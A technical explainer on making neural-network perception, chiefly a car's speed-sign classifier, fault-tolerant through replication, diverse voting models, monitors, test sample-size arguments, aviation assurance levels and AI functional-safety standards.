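The decision function adds up the networks' scores but leaves out any network that finishes too early or too late. It also excludes a network that has disagreed with the group on more than four images in a row. This rule suits CIFAR-10, where successive images are unrelated. In a car, a healthy network that misreads one sign may disagree for 30 frames, and the rule would exclude it as faulty. A team would have to count disagreements by sign instead of by frame.

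A fault in the decision function could be worse than one in a network. About 20% of the bits that affected the decision function reduced accuracy to below 40%. Duplicating the function solved the problem in these tests and used a negligible part of the chip.

Full TMR with one faulty copy returns exactly the same answers as the original model, so the original test results still apply. The small networks may keep a similar average accuracy while getting different images wrong, and comparing accuracy alone can miss this difference. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also had the system give an answer for every image, so their results don't show how many wrong answers it could have caught by abstaining.

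### Coverage by failure class

In the table, M marks a measured result and I marks an inference from how the design works. The last column includes checksums as well as selective duplication.

| Failure | Identical copies on separate hardware | One model, altered inputs | Separately trained filtered models | Selective protection of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief error in a calculation | M: 100% | I: most | I: most, but hard to tell from ordinary disagreement | M: 99.78% |
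| Fault in a stored weight | M: 100% | I: uncertain (M: 0% with unaltered inputs) | I: most | M: at least 99.6% |
| Permanent failure of one chip | I: covered | I: not covered if all runs share the chip | I: covered if each model has its own chip | I: not covered |
| Model error on ordinary images | I: none | M: 9.7% fewer missed objects | M: 40.8% | I: none |
| Unfamiliar or manipulated image | I: none | I: some | I: some | I: none |
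| Frozen or dirty camera | I: none | I: few | I: few | I: none |

The 100% figures come from Jung and colleagues' tests, which ran three complete copies on one processor. Copies on separate hardware should do at least as well against a single fault. The 9.7% figure is SoftFusion's, and the 40.8% figure is for PolygraphMR's four full-precision networks with the number of correct answers held constant.

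The inferences about filtered models are the least certain. The FPGA experiment supports the idea that a set of different networks can withstand a hardware fault in one of them, but those networks all received the same unfiltered image. None of the measurements above injected hardware faults into the complete design a team would deploy, which combines input filters with separately trained models.

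#### Why 99.78% is not better than 40.8%

Each percentage is a share of a different total. The 99.78% is a share of the injected bit flips that would have spoiled a right answer. The 40.8% is a share of the wrong answers that a healthy network gives on test images. To compare designs, a team has to multiply each uncovered share by how often that failure occurs:

*remaining wrong answers = sum over failure classes of (number of failures × (1 − coverage))*

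Suppose a car reads 100,000 signs in 1,000 hours. The model misreads 1,000 of them, and hardware faults cause another 2 wrong answers. Design A catches 99.78% of hardware faults and no model errors, which leaves about 1,000 wrong answers. Design B catches 40% of model errors but only half of hardware faults, which leaves 601.

If the same system runs on a satellite, where radiation corrupts 5,000 answers in the same period, design A leaves 1,011 wrong answers and design B leaves 3,100. Design B is no longer the better design, even though the coverage figures are unchanged.

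The team should weight each fault class by harm as well as frequency. A brief bit flip spoils one frame, while a permanent defect can spoil every frame until somebody repairs it. The team cannot use good coverage of one class to excuse a gap in another that the safety standards treat separately.

Even figures for hardware faults alone are hard to rank. Mahmoud and colleagues flipped one bit per run and counted changed answers, whereas Soroush and colleagues assumed thousands of flips and accepted a 5% loss of accuracy. A system that passes the second test may still give a new wrong answer on one image in 20. The methods also differ in whether they correct a fault or only detect it, which matters a lot if the car has no good fallback.

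### When each design is the better purchase

Full replication makes sense when the function has to survive the loss of a whole chip, or when a supplier delivers the model as a sealed component the team cannot change. It also keeps the original test results valid, and it needs only two copies if the system can stop safely.

If the team can modify the model and is mainly concerned about bit flips, selective protection or checksums will usually give more coverage for the same cost. A checksum that only detects faults is the natural first choice for a function that can abstain, and one that also corrects them suits a function with little spare memory but plenty of time. None of these methods protects against the failure of the whole chip.

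Running one model on altered inputs suits a team that has spare processing capacity but either too little memory for three models or no access to the training data. The team should first confirm that the model copes with the altered images, since Medeiros found that accuracy fell sharply when models had not trained on them. The team also needs to protect the stored weights separately.

Separately trained filtered models are worth the extra training and maintenance when model errors cause most of the harm and the system has a tolerable fallback. Running them on separate chips also covers some hardware faults, but the same three votes must then handle both kinds of error. If one chip fails, the system can still detect a disagreement between the remaining two models but can no longer outvote a mistake. Adding an error-detecting checksum to each model would help the system distinguish a faulty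 chip from a disagreement between models on working chips. The checksum would add 7% to each run, raising the worst-case cost from 3.06 to about 3.3.

The same budget could instead go to one larger model, which needs no voting, gives fewer wrong answers and never discards a right one. The evidence on this choice is mixed. On the FPGA, three small networks beat one large one, but the large one was a poor use of resources because going from 20 layers to 110 raised accuracy only from 90.7% to 92.67%. In Latifi's comparison on CIFAR-10, DenseNet40 gave 69 wrong answers per 1,000 images. Four filtered ResNet20s with both savings gave 46, plus 39 abstentions, at about a quarter of DenseNet40's cost.

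On the earlier scale, where a wrong answer causes 100 units of harm and an abstention *a*, the two systems are equal when

*69 × 100 = 46 × 100 + 39a*, so *a* = 59.

The filtered system is better as long as *a* is below 59. The earlier example values, 1 for a blank display and 20 for sharp braking, are both well below that.

This calculation still favours the filtered system, because DenseNet40 had to classify every image. A larger model can also abstain by rejecting its least confident answers, which may remove many of the same errors. A fair test would give both designs the same limits on worst-case delay and memory, set both to abstain equally often, and compare their undetected errors.

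## Testing the system and arguing that it is safe enough

Comparing two designs at the same abstention rate shows which one makes fewer undetected errors, but the better one may still make too many. A team also has to set a target, gather evidence that the finished system meets it, and persuade an assessor that the evidence is sufficient. For the sign classifier, the target might be reporting a wrong speed limit for fewer than 1 in 10,000 signs.

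### Keeping the judging data apart

The team needs three sets of images. It trains the models on the first and uses the second to choose the filters, voting weights and thresholds. It uses the third only to test the finished system.

If the team also uses the third set to make choices, a mediocre system can pass by luck. Suppose the team tests 20 combinations of thresholds, each with a true failure rate of 1 sign in 10,000, and a system with that failure rate has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that at least one combination passes would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Results on the same images are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. A team that fixes a failure found in the final test therefore needs new images to repeat the test.

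The team should assign whole roads, not single images, to one set or another. Otherwise the same physical sign can appear in both training and test images, and the models may have memorised it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, suggests enforcing this separation through process management, tools, or a separate testing team or organisation.

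### A test sequence

Testing the parts before the whole leaves fewer possible causes when the whole system fails.

1. Each channel alone. Run every model behind its own filter on the same labelled images, and store each answer and its confidence. Report night and rain separately, as well as distant signs and dangerous pairs.
2. Joint failures. From the stored answers, count the images that two or three channels got wrong, and those on which they gave the same wrong answer. This needs no further runs.
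3. Filters. Repeat the counts of misses, false alarms and spoiled answers that guided the choice of filters. Then switch off one filter at a time. If undetected errors don't rise, that filter adds no measurable protection against model errors.
4. The voter. Feed it made-up outputs that cover every case described with the decision function, from ties to late answers.
5. Hardware faults. Flip bits in the weights, the intermediate results and the voter's memory, then switch off a whole processor. Include faults that reach two channels at once, such as a drop in a shared power supply. The system should report a lost channel as well as outvote it.
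6. Timing. On the final hardware, at its highest operating temperature, play a long run of images on which the channels disagree. Record the slowest response and any backlog.
7. The fallback. Force abstentions at the worst moments. If the car holds the last confirmed limit, make the system abstain as the car leaves a fast road and enters a 20 zone. Check that the fallback doesn't depend on the camera that caused the abstention.

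The complete system then runs once on the third set of images.

Full replication needs less testing. There is only one model to measure, so step 2 drops out, and step 5 matters more.

Simulation helps with steps 5 and 7 because a tester can combine faults and road situations that would be too dangerous to stage. The team has to show that the simulator resembles real road conditions. For example, a simulator that doesn't model lens glare can't test the low-sun case.

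### How many inputs the final test needs

Let *p* be the probability that the system gives a wrong answer on one test input. If the inputs are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a failure is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The team wants a system with *p* = 1 in 10,000 to have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

*0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05*, so *n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999*, or about 29,960.

About 30,000 independent test inputs without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. In general, supporting a limit of *p* at this confidence takes about *n ≈ 3/p* failure-free inputs. The 95% means that a system at or above the limit would pass at most one such test in 20, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

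A failure doesn't have to end the project, but it makes the required test larger.

| Failures allowed | Independent inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

The team has to pick a row before testing starts, because adding images until the count looks acceptable invalidates the calculation. The top row needs the fewest images, but it rejects many good systems. A system that fails on 1 sign in 20,000, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of passing without a failure.

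If the system abstains on 10% of the 30,000 images, the test contains only 27,000 answers. The limit is still 1 in 10,000 per image, so it rises to about 1 in 9,000 per answer.

The experiments described earlier fall far short of this target. Even the best pair of digit networks in Doran and Reif's study made 17 undetected errors on 10,000 images. The target is also modest, since it would allow a car that reads 100,000 signs in 1,000 hours to get ten speed limits wrong, or one every 100 hours. Demonstrating a target of one in ten million would require 30 million independent signs without a failure.

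#### Why 30,000 video frames are not enough

A sign that stays in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames at 30 frames a second. A film with 30,000 such frames lasts less than 17 minutes and shows only 500 signs. If the system reads each sign either correctly in every frame or wrongly in every frame, the film provides 500 independent tests. If the system passes them all, the tests support an upper limit of about 1 in 167 on the rate of misread signs.

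In practice, the frames of one sign are similar but not identical. With *m* frames per sign and a correlation of *ρ* between failures on two frames of the same sign, the effective number of inputs is roughly

*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

If each encounter with a sign gives *m* = 60 frames with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5 between them, 30,000 frames provide about as much information as 980 independent ones. Signs filmed on the same drive also share the weather, the light and any dirt on the lens, so they are not fully independent either. It is safest to count each encounter as one sample and to spread the encounters over many roads, days and cars.

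#### Test images that don't match the road

TR 5469 recommends adding rare, high-impact events to the data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This finds dangerous failures sooner, but the raw failure count no longer estimates the failure rate on the road. To estimate that rate, the team has to weight the results for each condition by how often the car encounters it.

Suppose the system misreads 0.5% of signs in fog and 0.01% in clear weather. If fog makes up 2% of driving, the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.5% + 0.98 × 0.01%, or about 0.02%. In a winter with 10% fog it is about 0.06%, three times as high, although the system hasn't changed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this as one cause of distribution shift. It explains that training trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so errors increase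 when the rare cases become common.

### Why separately measured rates cannot be multiplied

A team might hope to avoid the large test by measuring each channel's failure rate on a few thousand images and multiplying the rates. If three channels each fail on 1% of images, the estimated rate at which all three fail together is one image in a million.

Multiplying the channels' failure rates assumes that failures are independent, which shared training data and hard images make unlikely. The separate rates put only loose limits on how often the channels fail together. If three channels each fail on 1% of images, all three can fail together on between 0% and 1% of images. A majority vote can fail on between 0% and 1.5%, reaching 1.5% when every failure coincides with exactly one other channel's.

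The same mistake is easy to make with a gating filter. If the filter misses 20% of bad images and the vote is wrong on 10% of bad images, multiplying the two rates gives 2%. But the images that get past the filter may include all the ones the vote gets wrong, in which case the car receives wrong answers for 10% of bad images. Finding the actual rate requires testing the filter and the vote on the same images.

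### Assurance levels and credit for redundancy

Since testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates, safety standards also regulate how a part is developed. A part whose failure could cause more harm gets a higher assurance level, which requires more rigorous development. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the five development assurance levels (DALs) used in civil aviation, from A for the most critical functions to E. These levels address systematic errors, which are mistakes in specification, design and development. A separate requirement limits failures per operating hour.

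Redundancy can lower the DAL that one part needs. If a function needs DAL A, a typical arrangement gives DAL A to a simple monitor and only DAL C to the complex part it checks. The complex part can then be allowed more mistakes, because the monitor should catch the dangerous ones. This saves money if the monitor is much simpler than the complex part.

Full replication doesn't qualify for this kind of credit, because identical copies contain the same development mistakes. It helps only to meet the limit on random failures per hour.

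Fenn and colleagues give three conditions for claiming the credit when the monitor and its backup have DAL A and the complex part is a machine-learning function:

1. The machine-learning function reaches at least DAL C, and the design hasn't already claimed the same credit at a higher level.
2. The monitor correctly detects all failure conditions of the function under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the function can make the monitor fail.

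Partitioning the hardware and software may satisfy the third condition. Fenn and colleagues doubt that a team can meet the other two. Aviation has no agreed way to show that a trained network meets a given level, and no broadly accepted way to calculate its failure rate. For the second condition, it is hard to specify a detector for an error that nobody anticipated.

The rule that a design may claim credit only once is easy to break by accident. Suppose the car's designers have already lowered the level of the sign classifier because a map of speed limits backs it up. The classifier's team cannot then use its three channels as a reason to lower the level of each channel again.

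The one simple part of the voting design, the voter, could be developed to a high assurance level, but it can't check whether an agreed answer is true. The parts that could check this are all trained networks. Three networks developed to a low level can't be counted as one function at a high level unless the team can show that they rarely fail together, which requires the large test that the credit was supposed to replace. Voting can still reduce errors a great deal, but it is hard to justify a lower assurance level on that basis.

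### Monitors, backups and routing

Fenn and colleagues examine several designs that rely on something other than agreement between networks.

| Design | What judges the answer | What follows an alarm | Main difficulty with camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting among different models | The other models | Abstention and fallback | Models share mistakes |
| Active monitor | A simpler part that checks inputs or outputs | The output becomes invalid | A wrong answer can look plausible |
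| Conventional backup | The main function checks itself | The backup takes over | Networks can be confidently wrong |
| Runtime assurance | Highly assured monitors | A switch to an assured alternative | The monitors must catch every dangerous failure |
| Routing by input | A selector that knows where each channel works | No spare channel for that input | Knowing where each channel works |

An active monitor only blocks bad outputs, so it suits a function that can be allowed to stop, such as the dashboard display. A conventional backup keeps the function available, but the main function has to detect its own failure. Combining the two removes that weakness because a separate monitor triggers the switch to the backup.

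Runtime assurance is the general form of this combination. Its monitors can check the inputs, the outputs and the function's internal behaviour. Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that it works in aviation, and cite work on a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. A monitor for that purpose can compare the predicted flight path with the terrain. A monitor for a sign classifier can't make a similar calculation, because physics doesn't determine whether a speed limit of 70 is correct.

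Tests also need to check how often the system relies on each part. If the monitor rejects the classifier on 40% of roads, the backup has to be good enough for regular use. Switching between the two can itself cause harm, for example if the speed limit jumps between 30 and 50 every few seconds and the car brakes and accelerates each time.

The monitor's position affects where the input filters should go. If the gating filter checks an image that the classifier's software has already resized and normalised, that software must meet the same high safety level as the monitor, because a mistake in it could stop the monitor from detecting a problem. It is cheaper to give the gating filter the raw image and leave the transforming filters inside the less critical part of the system.

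Routing inputs to different channels does not make a system redundant, although the two designs look similar. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks handle most situations and a lookup table handles those where the networks perform poorly. Only one channel covers each situation, so if that channel fails, the system loses the function in that situation. All the channels and the selector keep the full assurance level. The benefit is that the networks need much less memory and power than a table covering all inputs.

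The voting design can also be used within runtime assurance. Fenn and colleagues consider using several simpler models within the monitored function, but leave open whether that makes monitoring easier. To catch false detections, they also suggest two channels with different sensors and detectors, with a vote or sensor fusion to resolve disagreements. For the sign classifier, it might be sensible to use three voting models with a map-based monitor outside them, so that the vehicle never speeds up only because the networks agree.

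### Can a simple monitor judge a better model?

Jha, Rushby and Shankar, whose 2020 work Fenn and colleagues discuss, raise an objection to monitors with their own sensors. The main perception system will have better sensors and more computing power than its monitor. If the monitor could still recognise a pedestrian more reliably, the car should use it to drive. If it can't, it will overrule right answers and accept wrong ones.

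Checking a recognition result can be easier than producing it. The shape check by Doran and Veljanovska confirms that a stop sign has eight corners, although it cannot read signs. A comparison with map data can reject a speed limit of 70 in a village without using the image. Such checks cover only part of the function, though, and nobody has an equally simple test for whether a shape in the dark is a person.

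The monitor can also check the operating conditions instead of the model's answer. A separate light or rain sensor can detect when the car has left the conditions in which the models were tested. This works for known causes of failure. But the National Academies report warns that a condition detector based on machine learning also makes errors, and that novelty detection is never perfect. A network learns only the features it needed in training, so it may represent a new kind of object exactly as it represents a familiar one.

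Jha and colleagues propose that the monitor build its model of the surroundings from the same sensor inputs as the main system. This removes the gap in sensors, but the two systems again share a camera, so mud or glare can affect both. Fenn and colleagues leave the assessment of this design to future work.

Another option is to restrict the car's actions instead of its perception outputs. For example, a supervisor could forbid the car from accelerating when only a camera reading supports it. TR 5469 points out that if such limits are too tight, the system behaves like the limiter and the learned component brings no benefit.

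The objection is therefore most serious for open-ended perception, such as detecting people, and less serious for speed limits, which can be checked against maps and road types. Where no simple check exists, a second capable model is probably the best check available. This is the strongest argument for voting, but the second model still lacks a high assurance level.

### What the standards say about redundancy

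ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (January 2024), the original edition of TR 5469, notes that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. As a technical report, it sets no requirements but describes options, including a non-AI backup, a supervisor that keeps actions within safe limits, and redundant models with a voter. The supervisor may use AI if the team can justify its independence from the main system.

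The report recommends combining redundancy with diversity in development teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors, self-checks and AI techniques. Separate labelling rules are valuable because of the shared-label problem. The report also accepts an argument, supported by verification and simulation, that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation is limited evidence for this, because it can show only that the team found no such failures.

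A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its first part will set requirements, including some on architectures, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples of application and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

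For cars, ISO published *Road vehicles* (2024) as ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. The final draft includes architectural measures to control and mitigate failures, and one clause gives examples. In March 2026, ISO registered a preliminary work item for a series of full standards on the same subject.

Fenn and colleagues cite eleven general principles of fail-safe design from the American and European aviation regulators, including redundancy and backup systems. A design usually needs two or more of them. Guidance specific to machine learning is less settled. Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the 2021 concept paper from EASA, the European regulator, did not yet support highly critical applications, and that the draft process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE left its guidance on architecture largely implicit.

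EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) later invited comments on the draft standard until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Applicants should check the current status of both this standard and EASA's guidance before relying on either.

### Monitoring in service

Roads, cameras and weather change after the final test, so its results may no longer hold, and the car should keep recording how its channels behave.

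| Signal | Likely causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One channel disagrees more with the other two | Fault in its processor, weights or filter | Test that channel with stored images |
| All channels disagree more | New signs, bad weather, ageing camera | Label a sample of recent images |
| Abstentions rise | The same, or a badly set gating threshold | Separate filter alarms from voting failures |
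| Deadlines are missed | Overheating, more third-channel runs, other software | Check the slowest images and the backlog |
| The channels never disagree | Disconnected filter, same model loaded twice, frozen frame | Feed in images known to cause disagreement |

The team needs a normal range for each signal. If the channels normally disagree on 4% of signs, 1,000 signs should produce about 40 disagreements, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 60 is more than three standard deviations above the expected count. Bad weather affects many signs in a row and widens the range, so the team should set the alarm threshold from recorded drives.

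Perfect agreement is as suspicious as frequent disagreement. If the disagreement rate is normally 4%, the chance of 200 signs in a row without a disagreement is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,500, so such a run may mean that the comparator is broken. In full replication, agreement is normal and can't reveal this fault, so the system has to inject a false mismatch from time to time and check that the alarm goes off.

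None of these signals reveals an image on which all channels give the same wrong answer. To find such images, the team has to get people to label a random sample of the accepted answers, or compare the answers with a map. TR 5469 also recommends feeding incidents back into the test scenarios.

Retraining can invalidate every threshold. The old confidence threshold may not suit the new model, and a gating filter that uses the model's activations will get different inputs. Even if only one channel changes, the team won't know how much its failures overlap with those of the other two until it counts joint failures again. So the team has to repeat the affected steps, reset the thresholds and test the new version on fresh images.

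Retraining can also make the channels more alike. The natural response to misread signs is to add them to the training data of all three models. Each model will probably improve, but the models then share more data, and any wrong label among the new images goes into all three. Giving some of the new images to only one or two channels preserves more of the difference between them, but the channels left out will be somewhat less accurate than if they had been trained on those images too.
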